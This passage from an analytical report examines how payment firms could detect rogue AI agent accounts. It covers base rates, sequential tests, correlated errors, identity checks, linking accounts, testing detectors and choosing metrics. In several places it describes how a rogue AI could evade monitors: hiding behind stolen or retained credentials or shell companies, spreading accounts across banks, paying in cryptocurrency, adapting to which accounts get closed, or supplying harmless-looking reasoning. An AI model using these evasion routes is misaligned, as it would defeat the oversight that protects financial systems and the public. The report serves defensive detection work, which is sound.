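| Canale and Soulis, broader behavioural rule | 83% | 44% | 530,000 | 22,000-fold |
| Korolev, top 0.1% (automation only) | 79% | about 0.1% | 1,300 | 53-fold |
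| Korolev, top 0.01% (automation only) | 29% | about 0.01% | 350 | 14-fold |

The fourth column also gives the cut needed to reach 50% precision.

The detectors of misbehaving agents in the first four rows would need to lower their false-positive rates by a factor of about 430 to 6,200 to reach 4% precision, and by four to five orders of magnitude to reach 50%. If rogue accounts were a hundred times more common, as in the high scenario, these reductions would be a hundred times smaller, and the o4-mini judge would need to lower its rate by a factor of about four to reach 4% precision.

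Stricter thresholds alone would not make false alarms rare enough. Srivastava and Paul's detector caught 69% of attacks with a review budget of 20% but only 26% with a budget of 1%. In two of their three runs, they could not keep the rate of blocked clean sessions under 1%, because many clean sessions shared the highest possible score and any stricter threshold would have blocked nothing. A detector needs finely graded scores to flag only a few accounts per million.

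Better models will probably help. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with o4-mini cut the measured false-positive rate about sixfold, and both are older models. Three more improvements of that size would bring the rate to about 40 per million, still roughly twice the highest rate that would give 4% precision. It isn't absurd to expect that much progress, but it would show only that a model can judge coding runs.

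### From code to payments

The coding results probably overstate how well a payment monitor would perform, mainly because a payment contains much less information. The StepShield judge reads a proposed command and the steps before it, while a payment firm sees an amount, a payee and a time.

In Srivastava and Paul's benchmark, four classes of session involve an agent whose reasoning gives it away, for example because it plans to evade a limit. Checks that read the reasoning flagged about 48% of these 141 sessions. Checks that used only the payment data flagged about 6%, no better than the rate at which they flagged clean sessions. The sessions are generated and the detector is one company's. A bank would normally have only the payment data, since it does not receive an agent's reasoning. A rogue AI that had to supply its reasoning could write something harmless instead.

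A coding run also comes with a task, so a monitor can compare the agent's actions with the request. Most agent accounts have no task description, although an owner could set spending limits of the kind Ogunsusi simulated. Many of the harmful acts in StepShield, such as deleting a database, also look wrong in themselves, while paying for a server does not.

An account has the advantage of a longer record than a coding run. It might make hundreds of payments, while the runs in StepShield have at most 20 steps. But more history did not help the judge much in a side experiment. Felicia and colleagues gave it one, three or five earlier steps or the whole run, and it did best with five. Recall was 62% with five steps and 60% with all of them, perhaps because the early steps distracted it. Only tests on real accounts could show whether months of payments would help a detector built to use them.

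## Raising precision with further tests and narrower searches

No published detector comes close to the false-positive rate that the standard example requires, but a firm does not have to act on a single flag. It can run other tests on flagged accounts, exclude accounts that are very unlikely to be rogue, treat accounts with the same controller as one, or start with a suspect. Each of these steps changes the odds that a flagged account is rogue.

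### Multiplying the odds

As in the example of 10,000 accounts, a flag multiplies the odds that an account is rogue by the detector's likelihood ratio. In the same letters as before, with the odds after the flag on the left:

p ÷ (1 − p) = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (r ÷ f)

In the standard example, the odds that an account is rogue before any test are 10 to 9,999,990, or about one to a million. A flag therefore needs a likelihood ratio of about a million to make the account as likely to be rogue as not, and about 42,000 to reach 4% precision (odds of 1 to 24). The GPT-4.1-mini monitor for coding agents, with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate, has a ratio of 17.

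The ratios of several tests multiply if the tests are independent, meaning that one test's result does not help predict another's, either among rogue accounts or among the rest. Suppose a firm has five independent tests, each as good as that monitor, and investigates only the accounts that every test flags. The counts below are averages.

| Tests applied | Rogue accounts still flagged | False alerts remaining | Precision |
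|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 560,000 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 9.1 | 31,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 8.7 | 1,760 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 8.3 | 98 | 8% |
| 5 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 59% |

Five tests have a combined ratio of about 1.4 million. They reach 59% precision and still find 79% of the rogue accounts, close to the recall the standard example assumes for a single detector.

The firm could run each later test only on the accounts flagged by the one before. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, describes how HIV testing is done in stages. People first take a test that misses few infections, and those who test positive then take one that rarely gives false positives. The follow-up test can cost more because fewer people need it. In the table, the first test is run on 10 million accounts but the fourth on only about 1,760. If the fourth test were a 50-minute human review,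 one person could do all the reviews in about nine months.

Balayla (2020), in *Bayesian Updating and Sequential Testing*, worked out how many positive results in a row a medical screening programme needs to reach a chosen precision. In terms of odds, his formula is:

number of tests = ln(odds wanted ÷ odds before) ÷ ln(likelihood ratio)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a ratio of 17 and a base rate of one in a million, reaching even odds takes 13.8 ÷ 2.84 = 4.9 tests, which rounds up to five. The firm would need four tests for 4% precision and seven for 99%. It would need fewer if the tests were better. The o4-mini judge has a ratio of almost 100, and three independent tests of that quality would reach about 48% precision, though they would find only about seven of the ten rogue accounts.

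*Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests* (2020) applies the formula to a single repeated test and concludes that sequential testing overcomes the limits set by a low base rate. That is true only if a repeat can go wrong independently of the first run. A laboratory may contaminate one blood sample and not the next, but a detector will normally give the same payments the same score each time.

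### When tests make the same mistakes

Five different tests can also wrongly flag the same accounts. Suppose that 0.1% of non-rogue accounts are so unusual that every test flags them. These 10,000 accounts remain on the list however many tests the firm adds. The next table shows the result of the five-test chain for smaller and larger groups of such accounts.

| Share of non-rogue accounts that every test flags | False alerts after five tests | Precision |
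|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 59% |
| 0.0001% | about 15 | 34% |
| 0.001% | about 105 | 7% |
| 0.01% | about 1,005 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | about 10,005 | 0.08% |

If every test flags the same 0.1% of non-rogue accounts, the likelihood ratio of the whole chain can never exceed 1,000 (100% ÷ 0.1%). Once those accounts are the only false alarms left, extra tests can only reduce recall.

If fraudsters run one agent account in a thousand, as assumed earlier, their 10,000 accounts alone could make up a group this large. Lawful agents that buy data all night from anonymous wallets might add more.

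Milder overlap between tests also increases false alarms. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* defines conditional dependence as agreement between two tests that differs from what chance alone would produce. According to *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, the share of healthy animals that both tests wrongly flag is the product of the two false-positive rates plus the covariance of their errors, a measure of how much the errors occur together. For two tests with a 5.6% false-positive rate, the product alone is 0.31%. A correlation of only 0.1 between their false alarms would raise this to 0.84%, increasing the number of false alerts from about 31,000 to 84,000.

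Dependence among the correct flags has the opposite effect. If the tests mostly catch the same rogue accounts, later tests drop fewer of them, and recall stays above 79%. The best set of tests would therefore flag the same rogue accounts but make unrelated mistakes about the other accounts.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers usually assume tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and manufacturers don't normally report how one test's results depend on another's. It gives two COVID-19 tests as a counterexample. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the test for the virus itself will probably be negative, so a patient may never test positive on both at once. Evidence about a rogue AI could also appear at different times. A batch of new accounts would attract attention in the first few days,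 while the absence of any contact with an owner might take months to notice. A firm that needed both signals would have to keep old flags on record.

Researchers have measured how far the errors of some detectors overlap, though not for payments. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages archived before 2022. Almost none of those pages contain AI-written text, so they treated every flag as a false alarm. The detectors had 5,278 false alarms in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. One detector had learned from labelled examples, while the other measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. They share no training data, which is probably why their errors overlapped no more than chance would predict.

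Visokay and colleagues also ran a commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. Their main detector, a free one from the same developer, had wrongly flagged 1,593 of these. The commercial detector flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593, so as a follow-up test it would have removed every false alarm. On its own, though, its error rate of two in 20,100 is about 100 per million, five times the highest rate that gives 4% precision in the standard example.

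Results from the same study show why multiplying published ratios is risky. The researchers had set the main detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human-written text in a standard collection. It flagged 4.5% of the archived pages that were entirely in English and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. If the five tests above each had a false-positive rate 4.5 times higher than in their own trials, the chain would produce about 10,000 false alerts instead of five or six. Doubling each rate would produce 176 false alerts and cut precision from 59% to 4%.

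The false alarms also clustered within websites, apparently because page templates set off the detector. False alarms could cluster in a similar way if a software supplier sold thousands of customers an agent with unusual payment patterns. Canale and Soulis found a small version of this on company computers. A setting that sends AI requests through the employer's own server made every script that ran a command look like an AI agent to their detector until they corrected it.

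### Requiring every flag or acting on any

A firm with several tests has to choose how many must flag an account before anyone investigates. The table gives the results for the same five tests, again assuming the tests are independent.

| Accounts investigated | Rogue accounts found | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 10 | 2.5 million | 0.0004% |
| At least three flags | 10 | 16,000 | 0.06% |
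| At least four flags | 9.8 | 470 | 2% |
| All five flags | 7.9 | 5.5 | 59% |

Reviewing every account flagged by any of the five tests produces more false alarms than using one test. A firm that can review a few hundred accounts may do best to choose those flagged by at least four tests, since this finds almost all the rogue ones. This rule still works if one test can't detect a particular rogue AI.

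Such blind spots are a serious objection to requiring every test to flag an agent. In the experiment by Canale and Soulis, no single kind of evidence covered every type of agent. Records of network connections were useless for agents that ran an AI model on the same computer, and configuration files exposed an agent that declared which server it used but not one with the address written into its code. Canale and Soulis conclude that pooling the different kinds of evidence provides coverage, while agreement among them provides confidence. Similarly, a test of card payments would miss a rogue AI that paid only in cryptocurrency.

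Acting on an alert from any one of several signals can work when the target is common. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) looked for "puppets", accounts that an operator coordinates, among 174,458 AI agents on a platform where agents post messages. It counted an agent as a puppet if it set off any of four signals: extreme posting volume (410 agents), group posting to the same thread within five seconds (27), posts less than a second apart (98,504), or near-identical posts (80,960). Together they flagged 66% of the agents, and a manual check of 200 flagged agents found that 94% were puppets. But flagging 66% of the agent accounts in the standard example would produce 6.6 million alerts, of which no more than ten could be correct.

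### Searching fewer accounts

Leaving out accounts that are almost certainly legitimate raises the base rate among the rest. Suppose 9.9 million of the 10 million agent accounts carry a verified identity, meaning a bank or card network has confirmed which person or company is responsible for the agent. If all ten rogue accounts are among the other 100,000, the base rate there is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than before. The likelihood ratio needed for even odds falls from a million to 10,000.

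The table shows how much depends on the two assumptions. It uses a detector with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Accounts without verified identity | Rogue accounts among them | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Highest false-positive rate for 4% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (no narrowing) | 10 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% | 19 per million |
| 5 million | 10 | 8 | 5,000 | 0.16% | 38 per million |
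| 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 100 | 7.4% | 1,920 per million |
| 100,000 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 3.8% | 960 per million |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% | 192 per million |

If only half of the accounts have a verified identity, limiting the search to the rest merely doubles the base rate. Identity checks therefore help little until nearly every lawful agent has passed one. Agent payments are far from that point, since most x402 participants do not use even the voluntary public register of agents.

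The last two rows concern rogue accounts that have a verified identity. An AI could steal credentials or set up a company with a hired director. It could also keep the credentials its owner obtained before losing control of it, which may be the most likely route. If five of the ten rogue accounts were verified, a search of the unverified accounts with this detector would find at most four rogue accounts, and precision would also halve.

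A verified identity is better evidence if someone has to renew it often. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* (2026) describes payment tokens, which stand in for a card number, that could specify which agent may spend, how much, with which merchants and for how long. If a token expired every few months unless a responsible person renewed it, an agent whose owner had vanished would lose its verified status. Mastercard also warns that a valid credential may no longer match what the user intended, and lists forged instructions, over-broad permissions and persistent misuse of tokens among the risks. These are mostly fraud risks, but a rogue AI could exploit the same weaknesses.

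Identity verification can also be treated as a test that flags every unverified account. In the favourable case it has 100% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, so its likelihood ratio is 100. Like any test, it can make the same mistakes as the others. Fraudsters, for example, avoid identity checks. If all 10,000 of their accounts were among the 100,000 unverified ones, a detector that flagged 80% of the fraudsters' accounts would still produce 8,000 false alerts. Precision would be about 0.1%, the same as if the firm had searched all 10 million accounts.

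If a firm stopped checking verified accounts, a verified identity would become more valuable to a rogue AI. The firm could instead search unverified accounts closely and flag verified ones only on much stronger evidence.

### Linking accounts

A detector is more likely to catch an AI that runs many accounts. If the AI runs 300 accounts and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance that the detector flags at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The detector could therefore miss 99% of the AI's accounts and still be likely to produce an alert.

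That alert is almost useless by itself. If the detector flags 1% of the AI's accounts and 1% of lawful accounts, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the AI's three or so alerts are mixed in with about 100,000 others. A reviewer who looked at one of the AI's flagged accounts would find it no odder than the rest. The benefit comes only if the firm can tell that the AI's 300 accounts belong together and judge them as a group.

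Suppose instead that each rogue account has a 3% chance of a flag and each lawful account a 1% chance, so that a single flag has a ratio of 3. A lawful operator with 300 accounts would have three flags on average, and the rogue AI would have nine. If the firm investigates groups of 300 with nine or more flags, it would catch the rogue group about 55% of the time and wrongly investigate a lawful group 0.36% of the time. The same weak detector now gives a ratio of about 150. Few lawful operators run 300 accounts, so the firm would have few groups to judge. If there were 1,000 such operators, the firm would get between three and four false alerts and have about an even chance of catching the AI. Precision would be about 13%, compared with 0.009% when the firm reviews accounts one at a time.

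These calculations assume that the detector's results for the 300 accounts are independent. They may well not be, because one system running identical software would probably make all its accounts behave alike. In the extreme case, the detector flags either all 300 or none, and the chance of at least one flag is back to 1%. An AI could try to arrange this, but accounts that behave identically are easier to link. If it varied their behaviour to hide the connection, the detector would have closer to 300 independent chances to flag one.

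Accounts can be linked by shared funding or matching addresses, as Ling and colleagues did with x402 wallets. The study of puppet accounts looked for near-identical text and for groups of more than ten agents posting within five seconds of one another. Payments to the same seller at the same moment would be a similar clue. These links can be wrong. For example, a company that opens wallets for its customers funds them all from one place, so a firm that grouped accounts by funding source might treat hundreds of unrelated customers as one suspect.

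An AI could also spread its accounts across several banks, so that none of them has a large group to find. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act partly addresses this by letting registered institutions share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. FinCEN counted more than 7,200 registered institutions in fiscal 2025, and about 65,480 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing. A bank might not be able to use the provision for an AI that had earned its money honestly.

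### Starting from a suspect

All of the methods so far start with millions of accounts and look for a few bad ones. Investigators usually start with someone they have reason to suspect and ask where that person's money is. The reason for suspicion supplies much of the evidence that would otherwise have to come from the tests. The next table shows this for a single flag from the monitor with a ratio of 17.

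| Chance that the account is rogue before the test | Chance after one flag |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.002% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% |

In the first row the detector is useless, and in the last it could reasonably settle whether to investigate further.

The United States has a formal system for this kind of search under section 314(a). Law enforcement agencies send FinCEN the names of people or organisations that they reasonably suspect, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN passes the names to financial institutions, which search their records for matching accounts and transactions. In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests naming 6,883 subjects. All but 58 of the requests concerned money laundering. The 13,887 institutions involved sent 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each subject.

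A positive response means that an institution found a match, not that the subject is guilty, so the figures don't measure the system's precision, but they do show how small the search is. Banks looked for 6,883 named subjects in a year when FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Tax investigators open few cases because of a report, but they searched Bank Secrecy Act data in 94% of their cases that year.

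A search for a rogue AI could start from an incident, such as a developer discovering that a copy of its model has escaped and has been renting servers. Investigators could ask the server company how the bills were paid, then ask banks and wallet providers about those accounts and any others with the same source of funds. They might have only a few dozen accounts to examine, several of them probably rogue. Among so few accounts, a detector with a 5.6% false-positive rate would wrongly flag two or three at most.

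The existing system would need changes to do this. It works with named subjects, and an AI may have no name beyond a stolen one or that of a shell company. It also covers only terrorism and money laundering, and a rogue AI may have committed neither. The larger limitation is that such a search cannot find an AI that nobody suspects, and people have proposed monitoring all payments in order to find those AIs.

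### What banks gained from machine learning

Banks already add a further test to their money-laundering alerts. A model trained on reviewers' past decisions estimates how likely each alert is to warrant a report, and reviewers start with the highest-scoring alerts. Ranking alerts in this way is called triage.

Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) tested such a model in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, using data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, where two of the five researchers worked. They trained the model on transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on the second half of 2016. It used about 1,100 variables, including the customers' backgrounds, two months of payment history and the outcomes of earlier alerts.

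The test set had 4,967 transactions. The bank's rules had flagged 2,557 of them, and its inspectors had reported 147 of those to the authorities, so 5.7% of the alerts led to a report. The other 2,410 were ordinary transactions chosen at random. Reviewers using the model's ranking would have to check 36% fewer transactions than under the bank's own system to find 95% of the reported transactions, and 51% fewer to find 80%. By calculation, the share of checked transactions that led to a report would rise from 5.7% to about 9% at the 95% target and about 12% at the 80% target.

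This was a test on old data, so it did not change inspectors' actual workload. Jullum and colleagues expect slightly better results in practice, because a real stream of payments contains more ordinary transactions, which are easy to rule out. The study judged the model by whether inspectors had reported a transaction, and they had only looked at those flagged by the old rules. It therefore shows that the model can reproduce the inspectors' judgement with less work, but not that it would find laundering the rules had missed.

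*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in live use at the Singapore bank OCBC, where all the authors work. It looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. Under the bank's earlier rules, reviewers confirmed 61% of the alerts as mules. In the new system's first month they confirmed 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That works out at about 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129, and about 33 false alerts instead of 82.

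These figures cover one month at one bank, and the bank's own staff measured them. The reviewers also saw a language model's written explanation of why each customer looked suspicious, which might have made them more likely to confirm an alert. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations can influence a reviewer's judgement.

Even so, 89% is far above any precision in the standard example, mainly because mules are common among the cases OCBC scores. Each week the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases and sends about 100 to reviewers, who confirm 89 as mules. At least one case in 340 is therefore a mule, whereas only one account in a million is rogue in the standard example. The 11 false alerts a week give a false-positive rate of roughly 0.04%, or 400 per million. With that rate and 80% recall, about one alert in 500 would be correct in the standard example. That would be better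 than any monitor for misbehaving AI agents has managed, but only about a twentieth of 4% precision.

*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025), a review of compliance technology, concludes that replacing rules with machine learning in transaction monitoring is still more an aspiration than a reality.

The obstacle to copying them for rogue AI is that nobody has a confirmed rogue account to learn from. DNB's model learned from 603 transactions that the bank had reported, and OCBC's from 1,680 customers whom the police or its own investigators had identified as mules. A monitoring firm would quickly collect thousands of alerts that its reviewers had cleared, though, and these are useful for training. When Jullum and colleagues left cleared alerts out of the training data in the DNB study, the share of transactions that reviewers had to check to find 95%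 of the reported ones rose from 31.5% to 37.3%. A firm could use its cleared alerts to learn which lawful agents keep looking suspicious, and so reduce the number of accounts that every test flags.

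## Testing a detector when there are almost no known cases

A vendor could claim a false-positive rate of one in a million before anyone had confirmed a single rogue account. A buyer or regulator couldn't check that claim against real cases, but could ask how many accounts the vendor tested, how it knew whether each one was rogue, and how high the error rates could still be.

### How many accounts a false-positive test needs

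Suppose a vendor runs its detector on n accounts that are not rogue and gets no alerts. The true false-positive rate f could still be above zero. The chance that the detector leaves one such account alone is 1 − f, so the chance that it leaves all n alone is (1 − f)ⁿ, if the results are independent. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

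(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so:

f ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a detector raises no false alarms on n legitimate cases, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30 cases, to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication in their own patients. Srivastava and Paul used it for one of their checks on agents' reasoning, which raised no false alarms on 80 legitimate texts. They reported a rate of at most 3.8% instead of zero.

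Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million accounts with no false alerts. The table gives the numbers for several rates from the standard example, with 80% recall. One false alert raises the number of accounts needed by more than half.

| False-positive rate to be shown | Precision at that rate | Accounts needed, no false alerts | Accounts needed, one false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
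| 79 per million | 1% | 38,000 | 60,000 |
| 19 per million | 4% | 158,000 | 250,000 |
| 7.2 per million | 10% | 420,000 | 660,000 |
| 1 per million | 44% | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 0.8 per million | 50% | 3.75 million | 5.9 million |

Three million is about four times the number of wallets that Ling and colleagues found had ever paid over x402 on Base and Solana. Only about 56,000 of the Base wallets had traffic that did not look manufactured. If a detector raised no false alarms on any of those, the test would show only that its false alarm rate is below 54 per million, so its precision could still be as low as about 1.5%.

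A good detector can also fail the test. If its true false-alarm rate were one in 2 million, it would raise 1.5 false alerts on average among 3 million accounts and have only a 22% chance of raising none. A detector with a true rate of exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of a clean result. If twenty vendors with such detectors each ran the test, at least one would probably get a clean result and advertise it. The same problem arises if a single vendor tries twenty versions. Arp and colleagues warn against a related practice in security research, choosing the detection threshold on the test data. The vendor should fix the threshold first and then report every test it runs.

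According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a statistics textbook, the rule also requires independent events with a constant probability. Agent accounts may not meet that condition, because many will run the same software. Suppose 3 million accounts use agents from 300 suppliers, and each supplier's agents either all set off the detector or all don't. If a test produces no alerts, the rule then applies to the 300 suppliers rather than the 3 million accounts, so up to 1% of suppliers could still have agents that set off the detector. If a new supplier with 100,000 customers were one of them, the firm would get 100,000 false alerts at once.

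### Knowing that the accounts are honest

A vendor can measure the false alarm rate by running the detector on a random sample of 3 million live accounts and investigating only the ones it flags. It does not have to prove that every other account has a responsible owner, which would be impossible at that scale. Some unflagged accounts might be rogue, but at a rate of one in a million the sample would contain about three, too few to affect the calculated rate.

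Checking whether each flag is correct is harder. A reviewer would have to find the account's owner and confirm that this person knows what the agent is doing. A hired stand-in could fake that confirmation. The cautious rule is to count every flag as false unless investigators confirm a rogue AI. This could make a good detector look slightly worse than it is, since it would probably flag two or three real rogue accounts among the 3 million. The vendor would then have a strong reason to investigate its flags properly.

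Vendors may prefer to test on accounts whose owners are easy to verify, such as large companies. That leaves out the unusual accounts that cause most false alarms, as well as accounts run by criminals. In the earlier example in which fraudsters ran one account in a thousand, the detector's overall false-positive rate was 0.081%, 81 times the rate a test on honest customers would have found. Arp and colleagues add that researchers should not remove cases with uncertain labels from the test data. This matters here because accounts with unclear ownership are the ones a rogue-AI detector is most likely to flag.

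Old data may also provide cases that are almost certainly not rogue AIs, such as accounts that software ran before 2022. Visokay and colleagues similarly used web pages from before 2022 in their test. However, a detector's results on trading bots from 2019 are a poor guide to how it will treat today's shopping agents.

### Staged rogue accounts

A tester needs rogue accounts to measure recall and will have to create them. Felicia and colleagues staged their harmful coding runs because real ones were too rare to analyze statistically and company logs were confidential. A tester could likewise have an AI agent open accounts, earn money and pay for servers without anyone approving its choices. The tester would keep the ability to stop it.

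By the same reasoning, if the detector catches all n staged cases, the 95% lower bound on its recall is the value r at which rⁿ = 0.05.

| Staged cases, all caught | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If a detector catches all 20 staged rogue accounts, we can be 95% confident that its recall is above about 86%. Catching 14 out of 14 is enough to show the 80% recall assumed in the standard example. This takes much less testing than measuring the false-positive rate, but the bound only applies to rogue accounts that resemble the staged ones.

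The cases may be less varied than their number suggests. Srivastava and Paul's test of agents' reasoning used 758 texts, only 51 of them distinct. If a detector catches all 20 staged accounts, but those accounts are variations on four scripts, the evidence is closer to 4 out of 4, which shows only that recall is above 47%.

The detector might also catch the staged accounts for the wrong reason. Arp and colleagues describe a network detector that learns to recognise the region most of its training attacks came from, instead of what an attack looks like. A detector could likewise learn to recognise a funding source or opening date that the staged accounts share. Srivastava and Paul checked for this problem by training a classifier only on features that should not matter, such as session length, and confirming that it could not pick out any type of attack. A buyer could ask for the same check.

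The timing of a flag can also show that a detector raised it for the wrong reason. In Felicia and colleagues' tests, the monitor that relied on text patterns typically raised its flag before the agent had done anything harmful. Only 23% of its catches came within three steps after the harm began, about the same share as for flags raised at random moments. Likewise, a detector would deserve no credit for flagging a staged account on its first day, before the agent had acted alone.

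A more serious problem is that a real rogue AI might try not to be caught. Srivastava and Paul's evasive attacks don't change once written, and the two researchers acknowledge that an adversary that adapts to the detector would be a harder and more realistic test. An adaptive AI could open several accounts, note which ones the bank closed and copy the behaviour of the others. This is plausible, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to learn how they were being scored.

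If a detector caught every careless rogue AI and no careful one, its true recall would be the share of rogue AIs that are careless. Testers cannot learn that share from staged cases. Recall would also fall over time, because the bank would close the careless AIs' accounts and the careful AIs would remain.

A tougher test would give the detector to a separate team, or to a capable AI model, and ask it to keep a staged account open for six months. The vendor would then report how many attempts it took. The result would still depend on the skill of the team or model, and a rogue AI that was better at hiding would evade the detector more easily than the test suggests. Recall measured on staged accounts is therefore best read as an upper estimate of recall against an AI that tries to avoid detection.

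### Auditing accounts at random

The rule of three also applies to the base rate. If auditors check 10,000 agent accounts at random and find no rogue ones, the base rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. That still allows 3,000 rogue accounts among 10 million, three times as many as in the high scenario. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million audits. At 50 minutes each, the average time a bank takes to review an alert, those audits would occupy about 1,300 people for a year.

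A medium-sized audit could still be useful. Thirty thousand audits would occupy about 13 people for a year and, if all were clean, would lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the rate in the high scenario. If the low, middle and high scenarios (1, 10 and 1,000 rogue accounts) seem equally likely beforehand, that result would reduce the probability of the high scenario from 33% to about 2.5%. The low and middle scenarios would stay about equally likely, because under either one we would expect the auditors to find nothing.

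These figures assume that an auditor always recognises a rogue account. If auditors recognise only half of them, the bound doubles.

The upper bound on the share of rogue accounts should not be used as an estimate in the precision formula, because an assumption that is cautious about the danger can greatly overstate the share of alerts that are correct. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that using 95% upper bounds to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. For example, a detector with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would have 19% precision if 3 accounts in 10,000 were rogue, but 0.08% if one in a million were.

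### Checking accounts the detector did not flag

Once a detector is in use, the firm investigates only the accounts the detector flags. If the detector flags eight of ten rogue accounts, investigators may confirm those eight and never learn of the other two. Recall calculated from the known rogue accounts would then be 100%, although the true figure is 80%.

Banks have the same problem with money laundering, and their compliance staff look for missed cases with "below-the-line" testing. They take a random sample of customers or transactions that scored just under the alert threshold and review them as if they had raised alerts. If many of them deserve a case, the bank lowers the threshold. This works because suspicious activity is fairly common just below the threshold. If 1% of the activity there deserves a case, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

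Sampling works far worse for rogue accounts. Suppose the two missed accounts are both among the 100,000 that scored just under the threshold. A random sample of 300 would have a 0.6% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewers would have to check about 78,000 of the 100,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take 34 people one year. If the two accounts belonged to an AI that was trying to avoid detection, they would probably score much lower and fall outside this group. Reviewers would then have to check about 7.8 million accounts for the same 95% chance.

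Sampling below the threshold can still find missed fraud, or a fault that keeps some payments from reaching the detector. A firm can also hide staged accounts among the live ones, without telling its reviewers, to test whether the detector flags them and whether reviewers recognise the ones it flags.

The best evidence about misses would come from rogue accounts found by another route, such as a server company's complaint, because nobody would have chosen those cases to suit the detector. The firm could check whether its detector had already flagged them. A few such cases would not settle much, since catching three out of three would show only that recall is above about 37%, at 95% confidence.

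### Scores that hide false alarms

Vendors often summarise a detector's performance in one number, but the most common of these numbers are nearly useless here. In the standard example, a detector that never flagged anything would have an overall accuracy of 99.9999%. A detector that found eight of the ten rogue accounts would be more accurate only if it raised fewer than eight false alerts.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a better measure but can mislead in a similar way. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen rogue account scores higher than a randomly chosen non-rogue one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

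Suppose all ten rogue accounts outscore 99.9% of the other accounts, but the remaining 0.1%, about 10,000, outscore all ten. The area under the ROC curve is 0.999, which looks excellent. But the firm has to review those 10,000 accounts before it reaches the first rogue one, so precision never exceeds 0.1%.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and it would immediately reveal this detector's low precision. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, explain why the two curves can look so different. When harmless cases are very numerous, thousands of extra false alarms barely change the false-positive rate, but they sharply lower precision, which compares false alarms with correct ones. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, demonstrated this by simulation.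 One of their classifiers found half of 1,000 true cases with a 16% false-positive rate. When the number of negative cases rose from 1,000 to 10,000, its ROC curve stayed the same, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from about 75% to about 25%.

The two areas can rank detectors in opposite orders. The table shows an example that Davis and Goadrich constructed and two programs that Saito and Rehmsmeier tested on finding genes for microRNAs (small regulatory molecules) in a worm's genome.

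| Test | True cases | Other cases | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Goadrich, curve I | 20 | 2,000 | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Davis and Goadrich, curve II | 20 | 2,000 | 0.875 | 0.038 |
| Saito and Rehmsmeier, MiRFinder | 111 | 13,444 | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| Saito and Rehmsmeier, RNAmicro | 111 | 13,444 | 0.886 | 0.054 |

In both pairs, a buyer who went by the ROC area would choose the detector with the worse precision-recall curve. Many researchers still rely on ROC curves. Saito and Rehmsmeier examined 33 genetics studies with unbalanced data and found that 22 used ROC curves and four used precision-recall curves.

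Joining two distant points on a precision-recall curve with a straight line is a mistake, and in one of Davis and Goadrich's examples it inflates the area under the curve from 0.031 to 0.50. *Resolving power*, a 2023 comparison of such measures, notes that the curve is an imprecise estimate when the sample is small or true cases are rare. With ten rogue accounts, changing the rank of one could alter the curve a great deal.

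McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common view that the precision-recall area is generally better when true cases are rare. They prove that the ROC area rises by the same amount whichever ranking mistake is corrected, while the precision-recall area rises more when the mistake is among the highest scores. They argue that the choice between the two should depend on the use, not on how rare true cases are. If missing a true case is much worse than a false alarm, a measure should favour fixing mistakes among the low scores.

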